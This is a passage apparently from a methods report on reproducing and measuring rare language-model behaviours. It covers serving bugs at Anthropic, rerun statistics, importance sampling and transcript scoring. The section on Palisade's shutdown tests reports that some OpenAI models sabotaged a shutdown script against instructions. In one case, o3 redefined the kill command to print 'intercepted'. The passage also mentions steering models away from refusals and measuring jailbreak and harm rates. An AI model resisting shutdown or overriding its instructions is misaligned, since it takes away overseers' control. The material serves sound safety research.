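The cause was a disagreement about precision. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some of the later steps to 32 bits. To see how this can remove the top token, suppose its probability is 0.501. One step finds this maximum in 32 bits, and the next keeps only tokens that reach it. If the next step uses the bfloat16 value, which is 0.5, it discards the very token that set the maximum. (This is a simplified illustration, not Anthropic's code.)

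Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when it rewrote the sampling code, believing it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in "approximate top-k", a fast method of finding the most likely tokens. This method is supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely candidates. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results.

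McAllister reports that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method and did more of the computation in 32-bit precision. It warned that this fix could slightly change which tokens pass the top-p threshold, which means the fix could also alter outputs.

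Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), at first listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by this bug. Engineers later investigated at length but could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, and they undid the change there as a precaution. They had full access to the model and its servers, which outside researchers do not have.

### Why the faults took so long to find

The routing error began on August 5, but Anthropic didn't start a serious investigation until late August, when complaints became more frequent. Its usual benchmarks and safety tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations, and the overlapping faults produced contradictory complaints.

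A small share of bad answers is also hard to see in an average. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and their answers are 20 percentage points less accurate than the rest, average accuracy falls by only 0.16 points. On a test with 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 80%, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Even if the normal accuracy were known exactly, a test would need about 250,000 questions for the drop to be twice the typical chance variation.

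Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and continuously running quality tests on the servers that customers use. It also began checking for unexpected characters before each release. This check can work much better than an average score because a correctly running model almost never puts Thai characters in an English answer unrelated to Thai, so a single case justifies a closer look.

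Some apparent declines in a model come from the application rather than the server. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about the quality of Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products and reports that the API was unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that each change affected different users at different times, so their descriptions varied widely. A researcher who tests a model through an application also has to account for changes in the application.

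### Random flips and shifts in the average

A single rerun may not show whether a different answer came from a token flipped by rounding or from a fault in the serving stack. Flips from rounding tend to average out over many reruns, but a fault can change the underlying rate of a behavior.

Let *r* be the rate of a behavior on normal servers, *r*′ its rate on faulty ones, and *q* the share of requests that reach the faulty ones. The overall rate is

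(1 − q) · r + q · r′.

Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.1% of runs on normal servers and 2% of runs on faulty ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted to faulty servers, the overall rate is 0.115%, which few experiments could distinguish from 0.1%. If 16% are misrouted, the rate is 0.40%, four times the normal rate. If the behavior never occurs on normal servers, every recorded case comes from the fault. One corrupted token in late August 2025 could therefore have led to an alarming sentence that researchers could not reproduce after the repair.

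Misrouting can also make results look more certain than they are. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a message had reached the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. If a researcher collects 1,000 answers from 20 long conversations and one conversation is misrouted early, about 50 answers may share the same fault. Error bars calculated as if all 1,000 answers were independent would be too narrow.

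Many deliberate changes to a server probably don't move the average. A new kernel that only adds numbers in a different order may change thousands of texts but leave the rates almost the same. Quantization is more likely to change the rates, because it rounds the weights and so changes the calculation even if every later step is exact.

Timing helps distinguish rounding differences from configuration changes. Rounding differences appear among runs made minutes apart, while a configuration change is more likely to show up as a jump between dates. Such jumps are hard to detect in a rare behavior. If its rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a researcher needs about 12,000 runs on each date for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. A smaller set of ordinary prompts, repeated on every date, may reveal a fault sooner if the fault also affects common behavior.

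A fingerprint like OpenAI's can help a researcher tell when a system changed, but only if it covers the part that changed. It could have revealed the misrouting if the two groups of servers had returned different fingerprints. It would have been less useful for detecting the top-k bug, which could affect one request but not the next on servers with identical settings.

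## Rerunning a rare behavior: exact repetition, rates and recorded transcripts

A researcher who reports a rare behavior may be claiming that a model once produced a certain output, that a certain prompt will make it produce that output again, or that it produces the output at a certain rate. These claims need different evidence, and numerical variation is a serious problem only for the second.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Effect of numerical variation |
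|---|---|---|
| The output occurred | A complete record of the request and the answer | None |
| The prompt produces it again | Reruns under the same conditions | Can make every rerun fail |
| The model does it at rate *p* | Many independent runs and a rule for counting cases | Usually small |

### Showing that an output occurred

A failed rerun is weak evidence that the original output never occurred, since a single different token can change the rest of the output. A good record of the original run is more useful, and includes the exact prompt, the full answer, the model snapshot, the settings and the date. If the model was working as an agent, the record also needs everything its tools returned. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing a seed doesn't stop a webpage from changing, and suggest replaying recorded tool outputs instead.

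Because hosted models change, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, uses its saved measurements, not a new set of runs, as the reference for its numbers. It also lists the exact name and query dates of every model it used.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), which tests whether instructions to pursue profit make models misbehave, takes a similar approach. Repeating the experiment would cost only about $123, but it used random sampling and providers have since deprecated several of the models, so exact reproduction depends on the released data. The release omits the models' raw answers and reasoning, so outsiders can recompute the statistics but can't check whether a particular answer was misaligned. This omission would be a bigger problem for a finding based on two or three cases.

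### How many reruns it takes

If a behavior occurs independently in each run with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no case in *n* runs is

(1 − p)^n.

If a behavior's true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in 100 reruns. A researcher needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| True rate | Chance of no case in 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 1,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of a case |
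|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 48% | 0.07% | Almost zero | 42 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 29,956 |

The last column is close to 3 divided by the rate. Conversely, if *n* runs show no case, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. A hundred runs with no case rule out a rate of 5% fairly well but are quite compatible with 1%.

Seeing one case also takes far fewer runs than measuring a rate. At a true rate of 1%, 300 runs produce three cases on average, but could easily produce one or six. To get the standard error down to a fifth of the rate, a researcher needs about 25 cases, or 2,500 runs.

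Finding rare behaviors by trying many prompts makes reruns look even worse. Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts once each, and each has a 0.1% chance of producing something alarming. The team has about a 63% chance of finding at least one case. If it then reruns a prompt that produced one 100 times, it has only about a 10% chance of seeing the behavior again. The original observation would still be correct, even though that prompt was no more likely than the others to produce the behavior. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability.

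### Palisade's shutdown tests

In a well-known 2025 experiment, Palisade Research, which looks for dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of simple math problems. After the third problem, a message warned that the machine would shut down when the model asked for the next one. Palisade had instructed the models to allow the shutdown, but some of OpenAI's models changed the shutdown script and kept working.

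Palisade ran the test 100 times per model, as Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* confirms. The counts below come from TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025). The 95% confidence intervals use Wilson's formula, which works reasonably well for small counts. For an observed share *s* in *n* runs, with z = 1.96, the interval is

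(s + z²/2n ± z · √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Model | Sabotage when told to allow shutdown | 95% interval | Sabotage without that instruction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex-mini | 12 of 100 | 7.0% to 19.8% | 30 of 100 | 21.9% to 39.6% |
| o3 | 7 of 100 | 3.4% to 13.7% | 79 of 100 | 70.0% to 85.8% |
| o4-mini | 1 of 100 | 0.2% to 5.4% | 6 of 100 | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.7% | 9 of 100 | 4.8% to 16.2% |
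| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.7% | 3 of 100 | 1.0% to 8.5% |

The effect of the instruction on o3 is far too large to be chance. But models with equal underlying rates could easily produce some of the other differences, such as one case for o4-mini and none for Claude or Gemini, or 12 cases for codex-mini and 7 for o3.

A second team that repeated the o3 test 100 times should not expect exactly seven cases. To compare two counts, one can divide the difference between the observed shares by its standard error,

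√(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where *s* is now the share in both sets of runs combined. Results of 2 or 15 cases would each be less than two standard errors from Palisade's 7, so either would count as a successful statistical replication by the usual standard. Two sets of 100 runs are a fairly weak test, though, and could miss a real doubling of the rate.

Palisade described follow-up experiments in a July 2025 post, *shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. A reader replied that about 15 tries had produced no sabotage. If the rate were still 7%, 15 runs would produce no sabotage 34% of the time. The reader had also rewritten the prompt and used different tools, so the result is weak evidence about Palisade's original test. Palisade asked which interface and code the reader had used, and why they had done only 15 runs.

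Such details mattered a lot in the follow-up experiments. Codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 12% because Palisade had also changed the setup. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put their own instructions, had the largest effect and made sabotage more common. Raising the reasoning effort from the default "medium", used in most runs, to "high" more than doubled o4-mini's sabotage rate but made little difference for most other models.

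So 7% is the rate at which o3 resists shutdown with one prompt and one setup, not a general rate. Changing the prompt can shift the rate far more than rounding is likely to.

Palisade also published its code and unfiltered transcripts, so a skeptic can check that the sabotage occurred without running anything. In one case, o3 redefined the command that the script used to stop processes so that it printed "intercepted" instead.

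### Rare outputs at temperature zero

The arithmetic above assumes that runs are independent, but at temperature zero they often aren't. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 8 of 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman diverged from the rest at the 103rd token. If each rerun had an independent 0.8% chance of diverging this way, a set of 100 reruns would have a 45% chance of missing it.

But the branch depends on the state of the server. As before, let F(x, B) be a deterministic server's output for prompt *x* and batch state *B*. Let h be 1 if an output shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The rate at temperature zero is then

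Σ P(B) · h(F(x, B)),

where the sum runs over all batch states and P(B) is how often each occurs. The model determines which states lead to the behavior, while the traffic on the server determines how common those states are.

On an idle server that handles each request alone, *B* is always the same, so reruns will show the rare behavior either every time or never. A researcher who sees it every time might conclude that it is universal. Spreading reruns over busy and quiet hours helps, but the result still depends on that server's traffic as well as on the model.

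A low frequency at temperature zero doesn't mean that the model gives a branch a low probability. Rounding can change which token is chosen only when the top two candidates are almost tied. If no other candidate has much probability, the model gives each of the two about 50%, even if one of them appears in only 8 of 1,000 runs under ordinary traffic.

Greedy decoding can also miss a behavior that random sampling would reveal. Suppose a harmful answer begins with a token that has a 1% probability, and a refusal begins with one that has a 99% probability. The gap between their logits is 4.6, far more than the rounding differences in the earlier experiments, so greedy decoding will practically never choose the harmful answer's first token, however many times the researcher repeats the prompt. Random sampling at temperature 1 will produce the harmful answer in about one run in 100.

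In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful output greedy decoding misses. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They generated one greedy answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. An automatic judge scored each answer for harm.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
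|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly marked one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, since it flagged only 17.9% of requests. Still, some of the rarest cases may be judging errors, so a person should read them before anyone treats them as real.

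### Why a rate at temperature 1 travels better

At temperature 1, each batch state gives the behavior some probability, p(x, B), instead of a definite yes or no. The overall rate is

Σ P(B) · p(x, B).

The terms p(x, B) are usually almost equal, because rounding changes the model's probabilities only slightly. In the example with the harmful first token, a change of 0.1 in the gap between the logits would move the token's probability from 1% to about 0.9% or 1.1%. If two servers differed by this much, a researcher would need about 80,000 runs on each for the expected difference in rates to be twice its standard error.

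When two tokens are nearly tied, the contrast is even larger. Two servers might choose different tokens every time at temperature zero, while at temperature 1 both would choose each token about half the time. Individual outputs vary much more at temperature 1, but the rate depends much less on who else is using the server. Anthropic's newest models no longer accept a temperature setting, so researchers who use them can't choose temperature zero.

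If a company will run its model at temperature zero, its users will see the greedy output. In addition to measuring a rate at temperature 1, a researcher studying that deployment should test greedy decoding, preferably on the same serving stack and under similar traffic.

A change in the serving stack can still bias the rate if it affects the probabilities systematically or changes how the server draws tokens. Take a token with a probability of 0.1% whose only rival has 99.9%:

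| What the server does | How often it picks the rare token |
|---|---|
| Samples correctly at temperature 1 | 0.10% |
| Samples at 1.1 by mistake | 0.19% |
| Picks one of the top two at random 1% of the time | 0.60% |
| Applies top-p with a threshold of 0.95 | Never |

Each of these would hardly affect an ordinary benchmark score, but it would double the rate of a behavior that depends on this token, multiply it by six or reduce it to zero. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a study of how serving programs affect reproducibility, measures how far into an answer each program's output first differs from a reference. This is a good way to detect a difference between programs, but a researcher has to compare rates to find out whether the difference matters for a rare behavior.

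Researchers should state the sampling settings, spread their runs over several days and report the count for each day. If possible, they should also use a second provider or serving program for some runs. If the rate is similar across days and serving setups, the serving stack is less likely to have caused the behavior.

### Estimating and forecasting very low rates

Plain sampling becomes expensive when a behavior occurs once in 10,000 runs or less. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling. They first made an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which adds a list of numbers to the model's internal activations to push it away from refusing. They then sampled from the unsafe version and corrected for its greater willingness to cause harm. With *k* samples, the estimated probability is

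(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p_target(xᵢ) / p_unsafe(xᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer *i* is harmful and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the unsafe version does so in 20% of runs, with the same mix of harmful answers. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 1/2,000. Of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful, so the estimate is (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the researcher would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

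In the experiments, these estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method can fail if the unsafe version rarely writes a kind of harmful answer that the original model does write. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. The estimate is then usually too low, but if one of these answers is sampled, its very large weight makes the estimate far too high.

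Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so even an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to how the model will behave with real users.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this by studying many prompts. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behavior. If *n* prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one case is

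1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n).

A few unusually effective prompts often account for most of this risk, and a small test may miss all of them. Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability, p, tends to grow with the number of prompts. Roughly, −log p follows a power law, so it shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in prompts.

Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts produces the behavior once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the most effective of 1,000 produces it once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). With ten times as many prompts, the exponent is two-thirds as large. If the same ratio holds for each further tenfold increase, the most effective of 10,000 prompts would work about 0.2% of the time (10⁻²·⁶⁷), and the most effective of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time (10⁻¹·⁷⁸). The behavior might therefore never appear in a test of 1,000 prompts but be easy to produce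 with the most effective prompt in a large deployment.

The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their main misuse tests, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The forecasts rely on only the ten most effective prompts in the test, so a lucky or unlucky selection can change them a lot. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers.

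*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's answers, so it also works through a commercial API. It generates prompts from a fixed mathematical distribution and expresses one small probability as the product of several larger ones. For example, if 10% of prompts lead to an answer over 1,000 tokens, 10% of those to one over 3,000, and 30% of those to one over 8,000, the chance of an answer over 8,000 tokens is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. At each stage, the method searches for new prompts near the ones that passed the last threshold.

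Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often ten open models and two hosted ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long answers. They needed as few as 200 requests. But the generated prompts don't resemble normal use, and the researchers say the results are for comparing models, not for predicting how often users will see the behavior.

Their method assumes that greedy decoding fixes each prompt's answer, which isn't generally true of hosted models. A prompt might pass a threshold on one request and fail on the next. If few prompts are that close to a threshold, the error is probably small compared with the uncertainty from using only a few hundred requests. Repeating some of the requests would show whether the error is that small.

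### Scoring a recorded transcript

A researcher with an open model can check that it could have written a recorded answer without making it repeat that answer. The researcher gives the model the recorded prompt and answer, and looks at the logits it computes at each position. *DiFR*, a paper about checking which model a provider runs, turns this into a test that tolerates rounding differences.

The checker runs the whole transcript through a trusted copy of the model in one prefill pass. At temperature zero, each token's score is

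z(top) − z(recorded),

the gap between the highest logit and the logit of the token in the transcript. The score is zero if the copy would have chosen the same token. A small gap, such as 0.1, could easily come from rounding. A gap of 5 suggests that the transcript came from a different model, a different prompt or a faulty server, or that someone edited it.

One flip doesn't ruin the comparison, because the model always predicts each token from the recorded text before it. If it would have written "Queens" where the transcript has "New York City", that token gets a small positive score, and the model then predicts what follows "New York City". In an ordinary rerun, the two texts would have diverged.

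The test also works for random sampling if both sides use the same seed and the same method of drawing tokens. *DiFR* uses the same method as SGLang's deterministic mode, which adds a random number *g* to each token's logit. At temperature *T*, the score becomes

(z(top) + T · g(top)) − (z(recorded) + T · g(recorded)),

where "top" is now the token with the highest total. Suppose the recorded token has a logit of 10.0 and a random number of 1.2, for a total of 11.2 at temperature 1. If another token has a logit of 10.5 and a random number of 0.8, its total is 11.3. The copy would have picked the other token, but the gap is only 0.1.

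*DiFR* tested this on three open models with 2,000 chat prompts, comparing different GPUs, numbers of GPUs and serving programs. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. If 98% matched and mismatches were independent, a 300-token answer would match in full only about 0.2% of the time. Yet the average score over 300 tokens distinguished a correctly run model from a 4-bit version of it almost perfectly, because the score uses the size of each gap rather than counting only exact matches.

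Smaller faults were harder to detect. For one mixture-of-experts model, the average score didn't reliably distinguish hardware differences from a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or from a bug that picked one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. Both faults would distort the rare behavior in the earlier table. Checking on the same type of hardware or using a score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps solved the problem.

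Without the seed, the checker can use the probability that the model gives each recorded token. This method needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect some faults. It is also easier to fool, because a provider could run a cheaper, quantized model and adjust the temperature until the average probability looked right.

For a rare behavior, these probabilities also show where the output became unusual. A transcript might consist almost entirely of likely tokens, except for one with a probability of 0.3% that turned a refusal into compliance. The researcher can sample many continuations from just before that token to see how often the model switches from refusal to compliance there. This doesn't give the overall rate of the behavior, since the model may seldom reach that point or may reach the same behavior another way.

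A good score also doesn't prove that the model generated the output, since someone could have written a few plausible sentences by hand. *DiFR* similarly notes that comparing a model's internal activations shows that the model could have processed the text, not that the model generated it. Someone could also sample thousands of answers in private and publish only the strangest, though choosing the seed in advance makes this much harder.

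Most closed APIs don't allow such checks. Outsiders can't download the weights, and the APIs generally don't return probabilities for text that the user supplies. Some also hide the model's reasoning, so part of the transcript is missing. The companies themselves don't have these limits. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, computed the probability of specific harmful answers from Claude models in a single pass. Without releasing its weights, a provider could accept transcripts from outside researchers and return a score for each token.

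Outsiders can already do the whole test on open models hosted by other companies, by sending requests at temperature zero and scoring the answers on their own copy of the model. *DiFR* supports the need for this test by citing an evaluation in which some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 matched the reference's use of tools only 61% to 72% of the time.

### The case for exact repetition

Opinions differ on how hard researchers and providers should try to make outputs exactly repeatable. The strongest arguments for exact repeatability come from debugging and auditing.

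If an engineer can replay a failure exactly, a behavior that appeared in 1% of runs appears in every replay. The engineer can then examine the model's activations at the token where the run went wrong, or check whether a monitoring tool would have caught it. Without exact replay, seeing the behavior again takes about 100 runs on average, and each case is slightly different. Saving the seed of any sampled run is useful for the same reason.

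Auditors have a different reason to want exact repetition. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) studies a system that checks whether documents satisfy a requirement and records a verdict, a comment and supporting quotations for each check. If a second run gives a different verdict, or the same verdict for different reasons, a reviewer can't tell which record to rely on.

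The study tested seven commercial models, each through two services, and compared repeated answers to 49 prompts. Only three of the 14 model-service combinations returned identical text for every prompt within a day: two Gemini models through Google's Gemini API, and Claude Haiku 4.5 through Amazon Bedrock. For several others, the full output varied on 48 or 49 of the prompts. The study treats the verdict and the evidence separately from the exact wording, which is sensible because a reworded comment is much less serious than a changed verdict.

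One objection to exact repetition is that a system can repeat a wrong answer perfectly. The medical study measured only repeatability, not accuracy. Another objection is that the purpose of an audit is usually to establish what the system did at the time, which often requires a good record more than a rerun. Supporters of exact repetition can reply that a rerun also tests the record, since it can confirm an operator's claim that a certain model produced a certain verdict.

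Exact repetition is less useful for finding the cause of a behavior. Suppose a researcher replays a rare output with the same seed, deletes one sentence from the prompt and sees the behavior disappear. The sentence may have caused the behavior, but deleting an unrelated word would also change the logits slightly, and perhaps the whole answer. To show that the sentence matters, the researcher has to compare how often the behavior occurs with and without it, as Palisade did with its instruction to allow shutdown.

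The slowdown from exact repetition used to be a strong objection to it, but the objection has weakened as the slowdown has shrunk. Even a mode that doubles the running time may use less computing time than hundreds of reruns, for a research group with its own hardware. A slowdown of a few percent is still a large expense for a provider with millions of customers, few of whom need exact reruns.

### Outputs as draws from a distribution

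Many social scientists no longer aim for identical outputs. *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat outputs as draws from a distribution, not as fixed measurements, partly because commercial APIs generally rule out exact reproduction.

Their example uses language models to classify the sentiment of corporate filings, then puts the results into a regression. A regression estimates how one quantity changes with another, such as how a company's share price moves with the tone of its reports. Suppose the model gives each filing a score with random errors that are unrelated to anything else. On average, the estimated slope is then the true slope multiplied by

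V / (V + E/k),

where V is the variance of the true scores, E is the variance of the errors and *k* is the number of runs averaged for each filing. If E is a quarter of V, a single run gives a slope 20% too small. Averaging five runs reduces the shortfall to about 5%. So variation between runs can do more than add noise to a result: it can make a real relationship look weaker.

Cui and Alexander (2026) reach a similar conclusion about models that analyze data themselves. They ran each combination of six models, two prompting strategies and four temperatures ten times, for 480 runs in total. They found that the results varied considerably even when all the settings were the same, and they recommend running such an analysis several times and looking at the whole distribution of results. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* makes the same case for tests of AI models, and lists both hardware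 and deliberate sampling as sources of variation.

In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) count a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results. They point out that social scientists have long accepted this standard for work done by people. A researcher who pays people to label texts can't recruit the same group again, and even the same person may label some texts differently a year later.

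Some studies need only a few runs. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, found that averaging three to five runs helped with finance and accounting tasks, and that later statistical conclusions held up despite the remaining variation. But Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the choice of measurement could reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. The two results are compatible because averaging reduces random differences between runs but not errors that a model makes every time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore recommend using several models and correcting the results with a sample of expert-labeled texts.

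The main weakness of this approach for safety research is that averages can hide the important cases. Three to five runs are enough for a sentiment score but almost useless for a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 runs. A single catastrophic action also matters whatever the average, although a rate is still the best guide to how often such an action will occur. A report on a rare behavior should therefore give the number of runs and cases and include the full transcript of every case.

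### Whether deterministic outputs hide risks

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, go further and argue that deterministic inference is harmful. They say that a language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and that producing only one answer per prompt hides much of what the model can do. They report that deterministic tests underestimate both a model's abilities and its failures, and that jailbreaks, toxic answers and other dangerous outputs appear only when researchers sample many answers and vary the prompts.

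They distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism means every run produces the same bits. Distributional reproducibility means the frequencies of different outputs stay the same. Semantic stability means the meaning or result stays the same even if the wording changes. They think developers should prioritize the second and third.

Angell and colleagues' results strongly support the claim that testing with greedy decoding misses risks. A company that tested only one greedy answer per request would badly underestimate the risks of serving its model to millions of users.

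But this is an argument against testing only greedy answers, not against batch-invariant kernels, which make the logits repeatable and still allow random sampling. *Stochastic CHAOS* distinguishes deliberate sampling from numerical variation, but in its main argument it often treats losing one as losing both. Numerical variation is also a poor substitute for sampling, because it reveals alternatives only when the top tokens are nearly tied.

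Joshi and colleagues also object that determinism makes a jailbreak reliable once an attacker has found it. This is a real risk if a public service uses greedy decoding, since the attacker can test a prompt once and know that it will keep working. The risk is smaller with random sampling if users can't choose the seed. The same reliability helps researchers, and Joshi and colleagues accept that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging, checking that updates haven't broken anything and some scientific audits.

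Researchers with their own hardware can get both exact repetition and an estimated rate. They can run an open model at temperature 1 with 10,000 different seeds, using kernels that make each run repeatable. If 12 runs show the behavior, the estimated rate is 0.12%, with a 95% interval from about 0.07% to 0.21%. A colleague with the same setup can then replay any of the 12 from its seed, or use 10,000 new seeds to test the rate.
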